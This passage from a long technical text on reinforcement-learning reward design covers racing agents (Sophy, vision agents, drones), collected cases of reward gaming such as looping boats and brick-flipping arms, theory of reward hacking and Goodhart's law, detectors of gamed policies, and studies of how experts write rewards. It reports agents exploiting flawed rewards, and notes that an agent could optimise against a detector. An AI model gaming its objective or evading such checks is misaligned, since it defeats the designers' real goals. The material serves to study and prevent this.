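Performance kept fluctuating after training had levelled off. One saved policy might be slightly better at slingshot passes and the next slightly better in a chicane. The team had thousands of saved policies and chose among them in stages:

1. A first filter used simple races to find the policies with the best combinations of lap time, collisions and time off course.
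2. The survivors went through a set of tests of speed and tactical skills, such as starting and using the slipstream.
3. A committee studied the scores, plots and videos and picked those that looked most competitive and best behaved.
4. These policies raced each other in pairs, and the committee compared their team scores and collisions.
5. Test drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, raced the finalists and gave their opinions.

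None of these stages ranked policies by training reward alone. The judgment of the committee and the test drivers was the true measure of sportsmanship, and the reward only had to produce some policies they would accept. A peer reviewer called the selection process "quite crucial to the success of the proposed system" and asked the team to move it into the main text, but the team kept the details in the methods section for lack of space.

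Even with this process, the team couldn't find a single suitable policy for the start at Sarthe, where eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a chicane. Eight copies of Sophy could get through fairly smoothly, but with humans there was always some bumping. The team tried many variations of the reward for this situation. In October they used a policy that started well and switched to a slightly more competitive one after 2,100 metres. The Sophy that started at the front still collided with a human in the first chicane, slid off and dropped to last place, then recovered and won.

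### From July to October

In July 2021, Sophy beat three top players in time trials by about 1.5, 0.2 and 1.8 seconds. Four copies of it then lost the team event to four of the best Japanese players, 86 to 70, so being fastest when driving alone was evidently not enough to win against other cars.

The team identified three weaknesses. Sophy drove too cautiously near other cars, and at Sarthe it once slowed and moved aside to let an opponent through. It couldn't use its speed to catch a car 50 to 70 metres ahead, and it started poorly. The team added practice for these cases, improved the training opponents and enlarged the network. They also made small changes to the reward and the agent's inputs. Sophy won the October rematch 104 to 52.

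The training changes probably mattered more than the reward changes, but the team made them all together, so their separate effects are unknown. The human drivers also struggled more in October, which the team suspected was partly due to pressure from the faster agent. Sophy still received two penalties for excessive contact in the October race at Sarthe, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

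### The referees' objections

The first referee found the results impressive but objected that the team had achieved them through "plenty of human guidance". People had designed the agent's inputs and its many-sided reward, set up its exercises and opponents, and selected the final policy. This fitted poorly with the idea of an agent that learns from interaction alone, and nothing showed that the setup would work for any other task. The team answered that human judgement was necessary because sportsmanship has no precise definition and because people race differently from the programs used in training. They presented this as one of the lessons of the project. (Researchers have since had language models write rewards for the same game.)

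J. Christian Gerdes, a referee who works on full-size automated race cars, examined how Sophy passed. In one July race, three copies of Sophy fought each other for position and lost ground to the cars ahead. Attacking and defending slow both cars, so experienced drivers often follow for a while and wait for a corner where the other driver is weak. Gerdes blamed the passing reward, which covers too short a time for the agent to learn to wait. He also pointed to a slingshot pass Sophy attempted at the end of a straight, which left it on the outside of the next bend, where the human defended easily.

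The arithmetic supports him. Suppose Sophy makes a complete pass, from 40 metres behind to 20 metres ahead, and the opponent reverses it ten seconds later. Sophy gains 60 for the pass and loses 60 for the reversal, but discounting shrinks the loss to 21. Before weighting, the exchange therefore adds 39 to the return as measured at the moment of the pass, even though neither car has gained a place. The term's symmetry would prevent this net gain only if later rewards were not discounted, which is why potential-based shaping includes the discount factor in its formula. If the fight slows both cars, lost progress reduces the gain.

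The team accepted that Sophy had tactics but almost no strategy. They suggested that in July it had trained against drivers slightly worse than the humans, so it may have predicted that the pass would work. With tyre wear and fuel use switched off, a failed attempt also did it very little harm. Yet they had seen it try clearly ill-advised passes at Sarthe's final chicane and get a penalty, even though they had tried hard to discourage this and had switched off the passing reward there. The published paper adds that Sophy passes at the first opportunity on a straight, sometimes leaving the opponent room to pass it back. It will also try to pass a car that is about to slow down for a penalty, when a human might wait.

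After the October race and new evidence, including the different lines two Sophys took around the same pair of human drivers, Gerdes agreed that the agent had learned real passing skills, but his objection to its timing stands.

### The same reward with a camera

Sophy received exact positions for the track edges and the other cars. Later agents for Gran Turismo 7 drive using a small camera image and measurements available on the car, and their designers kept most of the reward. In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024) rewarded progress, penalized hitting walls and cutting corners, and added two penalties for abrupt or inconsistent steering. On three tracks, each with times from more than 130,000 human players, their agent beat the fastest human time in at least 94% of its laps.

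Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, extended this to races and published the weights. Progress has a weight of 1 and passing a weight of 3. Any contact with another car subtracts 6, plus half the square of the difference in speed. A complete pass over 60 metres earns 180 in addition to progress. If each tenth of a second of contact subtracts 6, that 180 would offset three seconds of rubbing against the other car at equal speed, so the weights penalise each moment of contact but don't rule out pushing past.

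The agent started last against 19 built-in drivers and won by larger margins than a human champion on two tracks, and most of the time on the third, Sarthe. At Sarthe it also spent more time in contact with other cars than the champion did, which Lee and colleagues attribute to chance differences at the crowded first corner. The agent had also trained only against built-in drivers, a practice that made Sophy too aggressive. Lee and colleagues also controlled contact outside the reward, by picking from each training run the saved policy with the largest winning margin among those whose collision time was below the champion's worst.

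### Drones and the choice of objective

Racing drones fly through a series of gates, and the usual progress term is the reduction in distance to the next gate. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) combined this term with a reward for keeping the next gate in the camera's view, since seeing the gate helps the drone work out where it is. The paper's drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 real races against three human champions.

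Swift's reward measured speed well, but flying as fast as possible is not always the best way to win a race. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time, which may mean too much risk when leading and too little when behind. Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower.

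In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) asked whether learned controllers race well because they optimise better or because they have a better objective. They compared a policy trained on gate progress with two classical controllers, one that followed a precomputed fastest trajectory and one that adjusted its flight around a reference path. Each cell in the table gives the average lap time and the success rate.

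| Test | Fixed trajectory | Reference path | Gate progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple simulator, used to design all three | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| More realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

They then separated the two explanations. A policy trained to follow the fixed trajectory did so less accurately than the classical controller, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser. They also used the same algorithm to train one policy on the trajectory and another on gate progress. Both flew well in the simple simulator, but only the gate-progress policy got through every gate in the realistic one. A trajectory that uses all the drone's power leaves none for correcting errors, and a reward for following it penalises any safer route.

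Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, seem to contradict this. They compared rewards for small cars, and the one based on distance and speed relative to a precomputed path of minimum curvature produced the fastest laps. But they trained and tested in simulation, where Song's trajectory policy also did well. A reference path may be good guidance as long as the model used to compute it is accurate.

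### Paying only for the win

Rewarding progress towards the next gate also constrains how the drone flies, because it favours the straight line to that gate. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) removed this reward in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*. Their drone earns 10 for passing a gate while leading, 5 for passing one while behind and 50 for completing a lap first, with small penalties for crashing and for sharp turning commands. They call this reward sparse, but a lap has six gate passes and takes about five seconds, so the drone can be rewarded more than once a second.

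They first trained drones alone. The table shows how many of 50 simulated three-lap runs each drone completed, as a percentage.

| Track | Progress reward | Sparse reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Figure of eight | 100% | 100% |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | 0% | 98% |
| Complex track | 98% | 94% |
| Complex track with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

On open tracks, the progress reward made laps about 10% faster. On tracks with obstacles, the drone had to move away from a gate in order to reach it, and the progress reward penalised it for doing so. Measuring distance around the obstacles might have helped, as it did in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava grid, but Pasumarti and colleagues point out that a route planned in advance fails if the obstacles move.

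Two drones trained against each other with the sparse reward also learned to complete the complex track with obstacles. The resulting policy won 91% of its simulated races on average. On the two open tracks, it won 84% and 100% of its races against the progress-trained drone. It also flew more cautiously after its opponent crashed, lowering its top speed from 9.9 to 8.7 m/s, a change that Swift's reward does not encourage. Adding a passing reward like Sophy's to the progress term often made results worse, perhaps because the two dense terms were hard to balance. Sophy's team found the opposite, so the value of a passing term seems to depend on the rest of the design.

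There is less evidence from real drones, with three races for each pairing. The competitively trained policy beat the progress-trained one head to head and lost less speed between simulation and reality (0.43 m/s compared with 0.76 m/s). But across all opponents on the figure-of-eight track, the two had the same win rate. One opponent flew badly, in ways the competitive policy had never encountered in training, and all three of their races ended in draws after it crashed.

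The sparse reward also contains nothing about fairness. It penalised a drone for its own crashes but not for causing its opponent's. In one real race, a drone defended a narrow lead by swinging wide at a gate, which forced its rival outward into the gate frame. Pasumarti and colleagues present this as a learned blocking manoeuvre.

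## Recognising when a reward is being gamed

When an agent games its reward, the training log can look normal, because the return keeps rising and only the behaviour is wrong. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected about 60 examples by 2020 (*Specification gaming*). The same few faults recur in the famous examples, so the behaviour is often a clue to the reward term that caused it.

### Bonuses an agent can collect again

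Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent got a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing none of it on the rest.

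Klassen, who quotes their account, fixes a small version of the problem by basing the added reward on a potential, so that a step back cancels the reward for a step forward. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping bugs to added rewards that lacked this form, and the naive bonus in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid experiment also lacked it.

In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark reported a similar loop in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The aim was to finish the race quickly, but the agent was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course, so it went round in circles hitting the same ones. Krakovna and colleagues classify this as badly designed shaping and don't mention a fix. Rewarding only the first hit on each block, or replacing the block reward with a progress term like Sophy's, would have made circling worthless.

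The story of the football robot is less well documented. In the usual version, David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a robot for touching the ball, because possession matters in football, and it learned to vibrate beside the ball to touch it as often as possible. Andre and Teller (1999) don't tell this story in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, but the scoring they describe would prevent the behaviour. They evolved teams of simulated players by recombining and altering the players' programs, and scored each team on a list of achievements that ran from getting near the ball to winning the game. Each achievement counted for more than all the lesser ones combined. Kicking the ball could improve a player's score by at most a hundredth of a point, while a goal was worth a full point and a win 20 points more than a draw. The reward for kicking therefore helped teams that couldn't yet score goals,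 but hardly mattered to those that could. The evolved team finished in the middle of the rankings at the 1998 RoboCup, a football competition for robots and programs.

### A measurement in place of the goal

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. At each step the arm could earn 0.125 for having its fingers at the brick, 0.25 for a grasp or 1 for a finished stack. The reward function counted a grasp when the brick was 3 cm off the table, since only an arm holding the brick should be able to lift it that high. One version measured the height at the wrong point on the brick, so the arm collected the grasp reward by flipping the brick over instead of grasping it.

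Krakovna and colleagues say the program measured the height of the brick's bottom face, which ends up on top after a flip. They consider that height a poor definition of stacking and suggest a fuller one, in which the top face must be above the bottom face and the bottom face must line up with the other brick. In Popov and colleagues' own account, the faulty term scored the grasp, so a better definition of stacking would not have been enough. They don't say how they corrected it. The smallest repair would be to measure from a point that a flip barely raises, such as the brick's centre.

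They also found that a reward for the finished stack alone was enough if each attempt began partway through a successful one. The arm might start out already holding the brick, for example. It learned the task within a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. This method removes the intermediate terms that the arm could exploit, but it needs a demonstrator or a policy that already succeeds.

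Sometimes the reward formula is reasonable, but the robot exploits an error in the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. An engineer could penalise sliding, but correcting the simulator's physics would remove the cause.

### Ending the attempt or doing nothing

An untrained walking robot can learn to fall to escape its penalties when the sum of its reward terms is higher for falling than for staying up. The problem is the total rather than any single term, so fixes such as a bonus for staying up leave the individual penalties unchanged.

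A robot can also collect a steady reward by doing nothing. Another of Popov et al.'s arms grasped the brick and never stacked it, because the grasp reward would stop before the stacking reward started. The final reward includes a term that rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carries the brick towards its place. Of the four rewards they compared, this was the only one with which the arm learned the whole task from an ordinary start, although they don't say whether they added the term to fix this fault.

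To discourage idleness, Andre and Teller penalised any player that never turned or never ran forward during a game. The penalty was larger than anything the player could gain by kicking or by keeping the ball in the other half. One turn and one forward run were enough to avoid it, so the penalty ruled out little beyond complete idleness.

### What happens when the agent improves

Collected cases of reward gaming don't show whether the problem shrinks or grows as agents get better. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by writing nine flawed training rewards for four simulated tasks. They trained networks of different sizes on each reward, the largest with a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, and measured both the training reward and the true reward.

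| Task | Flaw in the training reward | True reward fell as networks grew | Abrupt change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health cost counts too little | No | No |
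| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Video game | Smooth movement counts too little | No | No |
| Video game | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The clearest case is the traffic reward based on average speed. The agent controlled cars that had to join a busy motorway from a slip road. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, so the motorway traffic flowed freely and the average speed rose. Suppose ten cars travel at 20 m/s when they all merge. If one car stops and the other nine speed up to 25 m/s, the average rises to 22.5 m/s, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination. Average commuting time, which the speed reward replaced, would have made the problem obvious immediately.

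In four of the nine cases the change was abrupt. The agent behaved acceptably up to some network size, but just above that size the training reward jumped and the true reward dropped. An engineer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have had no warning. A close correlation between the two rewards was no protection either, since in most of the cases they remained strongly correlated even under the policies that exploited the difference.

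The count of five depends on which reward Pan and colleagues chose as the true one. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units, and the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. Many doctors would still call the safer treatment a success, though a patient who can't afford the insulin may prefer the cheaper one. The epidemic result is open to the same doubt. The larger network imposed restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it did worse on political cost.

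The four clean results did not all stay clean either. In the video game, larger networks did no harm under the reward that undercounted smooth movement, but training longer on that reward eventually lowered the true reward. Under the reward with a shooting penalty, larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points, but some agents exploited a bug that held their plane still at the start of the level. Jaeger and colleagues later saw a similar result in driving, where cars trained on the Roach reward learned to stand still when each update used more data.

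### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Would a more careful designer avoid all this? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for training rewards, or proxies, that are safe however the agent improves. They call a proxy hackable if some pair of policies exists for which

proxy return of A > proxy return of B, but true return of A < true return of B

If no such pair exists, a rise in the proxy return can never lower the true return.

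Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 only for the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, provided that all the robot does is choose which rooms to clean. Although this proxy ignores the kitchen, no choice of rooms has both a higher proxy return and a lower true return than another.

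That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose robot A always cleans the attic and bedroom, while robot B always cleans the attic and kitchen and cleans the bedroom on 99 days out of 100.

| Robot | Proxy return | True return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 1.99 | 2.99 |

Robot A has the higher proxy return and the lower true return. Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is hackable in this way in every environment with finitely many states and actions, provided the agent may use any mixture of actions. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Randomising lets the agent adjust those frequencies by tiny amounts, and outside these exceptions,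 some small adjustment raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies close to the best proxy return doesn't help, as robot B illustrates.

If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, every true reward has at least one useful proxy that ranks the policies somewhat differently and is still unhackable. But policies in robotics usually include some randomness during training, so a designer can't rely on such a proxy existing. The theorem doesn't rule out potential-based shaping, because shaping of this kind keeps the ranking the same.

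The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but not whether training will find it. The definition also counts harmless pairs. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would have a high true return and a low proxy return, but it isn't a concern if training fails to discover that behaviour. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition may be too strict.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly. The definition starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. A robotics team could run this test with its existing controller as the base. A method can also meet this standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate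 Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that, under the paper's assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy.

### Training past the peak

The true return often rises before it falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which in its common form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation.

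Suppose a robot divides its time between idling, the kitchen and the bathroom. Its owner values kitchen time at 1 and bathroom time at 2, but the training reward swaps these values. An untrained robot acts at random and spends a third of its time on each.

| Stage of training | Idle | Kitchen | Bathroom | Training reward | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
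| No idle time left | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first, the quickest way to raise the training reward is to turn idle time into kitchen time, which the owner also likes. Once the idle time runs out, the reward can rise only by taking time from the bathroom, and the true value falls. More generally, training raises the reward by the most direct route until it reaches a limit on what is possible, and then raises it further by making trade-offs within that limit. The early gains usually help the true objective, but the later trade-offs may not.

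To estimate how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments, such as grids and random networks of states. For each one, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then made a series of ten training rewards that moved gradually from one to the other. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

They also derived a rule for stopping in time. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards, a measure of how much they disagree about policies. Training stops when

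(gain in training reward) ÷ (change in behaviour) < sin θ × (size of the training reward)

In the cleaning example, the angle is 60° and the right-hand side is 1.22. The left-hand side is 1.41 while the robot is giving up idle time, then drops to 0.71 once it starts neglecting the bathroom, so the rule stops training at the peak.

The rule prevented the fall in all their experiments, but it stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle could decrease, even if the actual one would have kept improving. On average, it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the designer underestimates θ, the protection can fail completely. A team that can measure the true metric has an easier option, which is to save policies throughout training and keep the one that does best on that metric. Sophy's designers chose their driver roughly this way. The stopping rule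 is more useful where measuring the true outcome is slow or dangerous.

### How common is gaming?

None of these figures measures how often an ordinary reward gets gamed. The list of about 60 cases includes only failures, with no count of the rewards that worked as intended. It probably favours failures that are funny and easy to see in a video, since those are the ones people pass on. Pan and colleagues wrote their nine rewards to be flawed, so five out of nine is the rate among rewards already known to be flawed. The 19.3% comes from random rewards in tiny environments and includes drops of any size.

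There is some evidence that blatantly gamed rewards are rarely published. The audit of driving rewards suggests this, and Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that designers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. But readers can tell little from a published reward about how many earlier versions failed. Estimating that number would require a record of every version a project tried. The collected cases are still good evidence that each fault can occur, which is enough reason to look for it.

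### Finding the responsible term

A rising total return does not show which term is rising, so the engineer should record each term separately, along with each episode's length and the true metric. Common patterns in these records point to different faults.

| Pattern during training | Likely fault |
| --- | --- |
| One bonus keeps growing and successes don't | The agent can collect the bonus repeatedly |
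| A term reports success and the video shows none | The measurement doesn't match the goal |
| Episodes get shorter without more successes | Ending the episode avoids penalties |
| Penalties and movement both fall to almost nothing | Doing nothing scores too well |

The engineer should plot the true metric on the same graph as the training reward throughout training. If both are flat, the agent probably isn't learning. If the training reward climbs while the true metric stalls or drops, gaming is the more likely explanation. Because Pan's agents changed abruptly, finding no gaming in a small network doesn't rule it out in a larger one, and the engineer should repeat the comparison after any change to the network, the algorithm or the amount of training.

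Numbers alone may not reveal a fault in the reward if the true metric has the same fault, as in the driving benchmark where a crash scores higher than staying parked. Somebody therefore has to watch recordings of ordinary attempts as well as the highest-scoring ones.

When a recording shows odd behaviour, the engineer can apply Knox's loophole check, which changes the odd part and as little else as possible, and then compare the two returns term by term. For the flipped brick, the edited version leaves the brick upright on the table. The grasp term drops from 0.25 per step to 0 and the stacking term stays at 0, so the fault must be in how the program detects a grasp.

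The same calculation can also show that the reward is not at fault. Suppose the arm that held its brick and never stacked it has 50 steps left and earns 0.5 per step, the most that holding can earn under Popov's final reward. Continuing to hold the brick earns 25. If letting go means five steps without reward and then 1 per step for the stack, stacking earns 45. Stacking already scores higher, so the problem is that the arm hasn't discovered it. Raising the stacking reward may do little for an arm that never stacks, but starting some attempts with the brick almost in place lets the arm experience that reward.

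For teams that can't measure the true metric often enough to plot it, Pan and colleagues tested automatic detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, one that people have checked and found acceptable. They measured how often each detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, where guessing gives 50%. A detector based on the average difference in actions reached 88.9% on one traffic task but 45.2% on the epidemic task. Another, based on how widely the difference varied during an episode, reached 88.1% on the epidemic task but 57.1% on a different traffic task. These percentages are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies, but no detector worked well on every task. Pan and colleagues suggest that a detector could eventually become part of the training objective, but warn that the agent would then be optimising against the detector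 as well.

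## Revising a reward by trial and error

Most engineers find out what a reward does by training an agent on it. They write a first version, pick an algorithm, train a policy and watch the result. If they dislike the behaviour, they change the reward and train again. In the driving audit, all eight teams that explained their method had worked this way.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 people who had written a reward in the past year, half of them most recently for a robot. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their reward by trial and error. Eighteen judged a reward by watching the trained agent, and only two by calculating the return of example behaviour. The researchers then studied how trial and error affects rewards.

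### A reward made of four numbers

They used a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world, where a thirsty agent can't eat and the true metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. An episode lasts 200 steps, and walls block some moves between squares. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. Drinking ends its thirst, which returns with 10% probability at each step.

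A reward for this task is a list of four numbers, [a, b, c, d], one for each condition the agent can be in.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The metric itself is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues built rewards by choosing each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1, then excluded those that obviously reward staying at the water, which left 5,196. For each reward, they trained ten Q-learning agents at several discount factors and two learning rates. The learning rate sets how much each new experience changes the agent's estimates.

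The same reward could work well in one setting and badly in another. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged about 47 steps without hunger per episode at a discount factor (γ) of 0.8, but about 6 at 0.99.

To see how common this was, they ranked all the rewards in each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs of rewards that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by experts. A2C, like PPO, adjusts the policy directly, and DDQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

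| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
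| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that the better of two rewards in one setting is also the better one in the other setting a little over 53% of the time, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance.

Some of this disagreement is probably chance, because ten runs give a noisy average. In the first ten runs with [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents averaged 46 steps without hunger and A2C agents almost none. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 28 and 3, a smaller but still large gap. Changing γ can also change which policy is best under a given reward, so the discount-factor results do not reflect only how well the agents learned.

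The reward that ranked first at γ = 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], did better at the other discount factors than the rankings suggest. When the researchers ran it 1,000 more times at each of them, it did at least as well as the rewards that had come first there. This reward is the true metric on a different scale, since it ignores thirst and scores every step without hunger 0.55 higher than a hungry one. Among the 107 expert rewards, the plain metric [0, 0, 1, 1] was the best for both PPO and A2C. But restating the metric was not always best. At the higher learning rate, [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] gave about 38 steps without hunger, compared with 27.

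### Overfitting a reward

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it does well on the examples it learned from and badly on new ones. Similarly, Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit to one learning setup (the algorithm, its settings and the task) if some other reward does worse in that setup but better on average across a wider range of setups.

This matters most when researchers compare algorithms. Suppose a team adjusts a reward until its new algorithm works, then removes one component of the algorithm and sees performance fall. Performance may have fallen because the component is useful, or because the team tuned the reward with that component in place.

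*FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the same effect occurs in robotics. The researchers trained a simulated G1 humanoid with a reward that earlier engineers had tuned for PPO. PPO produced a natural walk, but their own algorithm, FastTD3, produced arm movements too abrupt for a real robot. The researchers strengthened the penalties until FastTD3 walked smoothly. When they trained PPO on the revised reward, it learned slowly and the robot walked too slowly to be useful. The comparison covers only one robot, and they judged the gaits by eye, but it fits the driving results of Jaeger and colleagues, where the Roach reward failed once each update used more data.

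### Thirty experts, one hour each

Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four US research universities to watch how they designed rewards. The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates, all with research experience or a thorough course in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the hungry agent while thinking aloud. They had to train at least three agents and submit their best combination five minutes before the end. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent came in the top ten.

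The food and water moved to new random corners for each agent, so the reward had to work in every layout. The first 12 participants had a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 got a 4 × 4 grid, where walking from water to food takes 3 to 9 steps.

Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two kept their first. All but one added some shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain metric. About half pointed out a specific fault before making at least one of their changes. Others guessed. One participant said of a number, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value".

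The researchers then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether an agent following it would eat as much as one following the best policy for the metric. This tests the reward separately from how well an agent learned from it. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts had submitted a reward that failed to describe the task in at least one layout.

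Many participants also rejected a better reward that they had already tried. One tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 0.2. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 overfitted by the study's measure. The study counted a reward as overfit if an earlier attempt by the same person clearly beat it with any one of three standard algorithms. This definition is loose, since almost any reward might lose to another with some algorithm. When the researchers averaged over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants had discarded a clearly better reward.

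These percentages shouldn't be read as error rates for robotics teams. The study covers one toy task with a known metric, most participants were students, and an hour allows few revisions when an agent takes 3 to 11 minutes to train. A professional team would have more time and would probably notice an agent that never eats, but it would also have to set far more than four numbers in its reward.

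### Scoring states one at a time

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should get a reward of 1, and that being both was worst and should get −1. Being only hungry seemed better than being only thirsty, so the participant gave these 0.3 and −0.35. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible.

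Adding up the rewards from one trip shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water in the 4 × 4 grid, and thirst returns on the tenth step, which is about average.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat once and become thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × (−1) = −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
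| Total | 20 | −6.35 |

An agent that spends the same 20 steps drinking earns about 6. When the food is only three steps away, the two choices earn nearly the same reward, so a designer who happened to test a layout like that might see nothing wrong.

The obvious fix, removing the 0.3 reward for being hungry but not thirsty, does not get the agent to leave the water. Drinking then earns 0, but the trip earns −9.35. The larger problem is the walk back, where the agent gets −1 for every step. Under the plain metric, the trip earns 1 and drinking earns 0.

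Booth and colleagues report that 83% of participants set their reward values by ranking how good each condition was in itself. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that the agent might spend longer in one condition than another. The algorithm maximises the sum, so a mildly good condition that the agent can stay in may outweigh a very good one that takes a long time to reach. An earlier study found that people without training make the same mistake when they reward an agent by hand.

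### Treating the written reward as evidence

If experts often write rewards that work only in the situations they had in mind, a robot could take that into account. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that it treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants and not as the definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour where they expect the robot to be used:

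P(written reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × T)

T is the true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the designer's test environment, and β expresses how competent the designer is. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

In their example, a designer expects a robot to encounter only dirt, grass and a target, and writes a reward for those three. The robot later encounters lava, which was not on any test map. Possible true rewards that differ only in how they score lava therefore fit the evidence equally well, so the robot treats the value of lava as uncertain.

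It still needs a rule for acting on that uncertainty. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and a square of lava could be worth −10, 0 or 10. A direct route takes five steps and crosses one lava square, while a detour takes nine steps and avoids lava. The direct route is worth −15, −5 or 5, and the detour is always worth −9. The direct route is better on average, so a robot that maximised the average would drive into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

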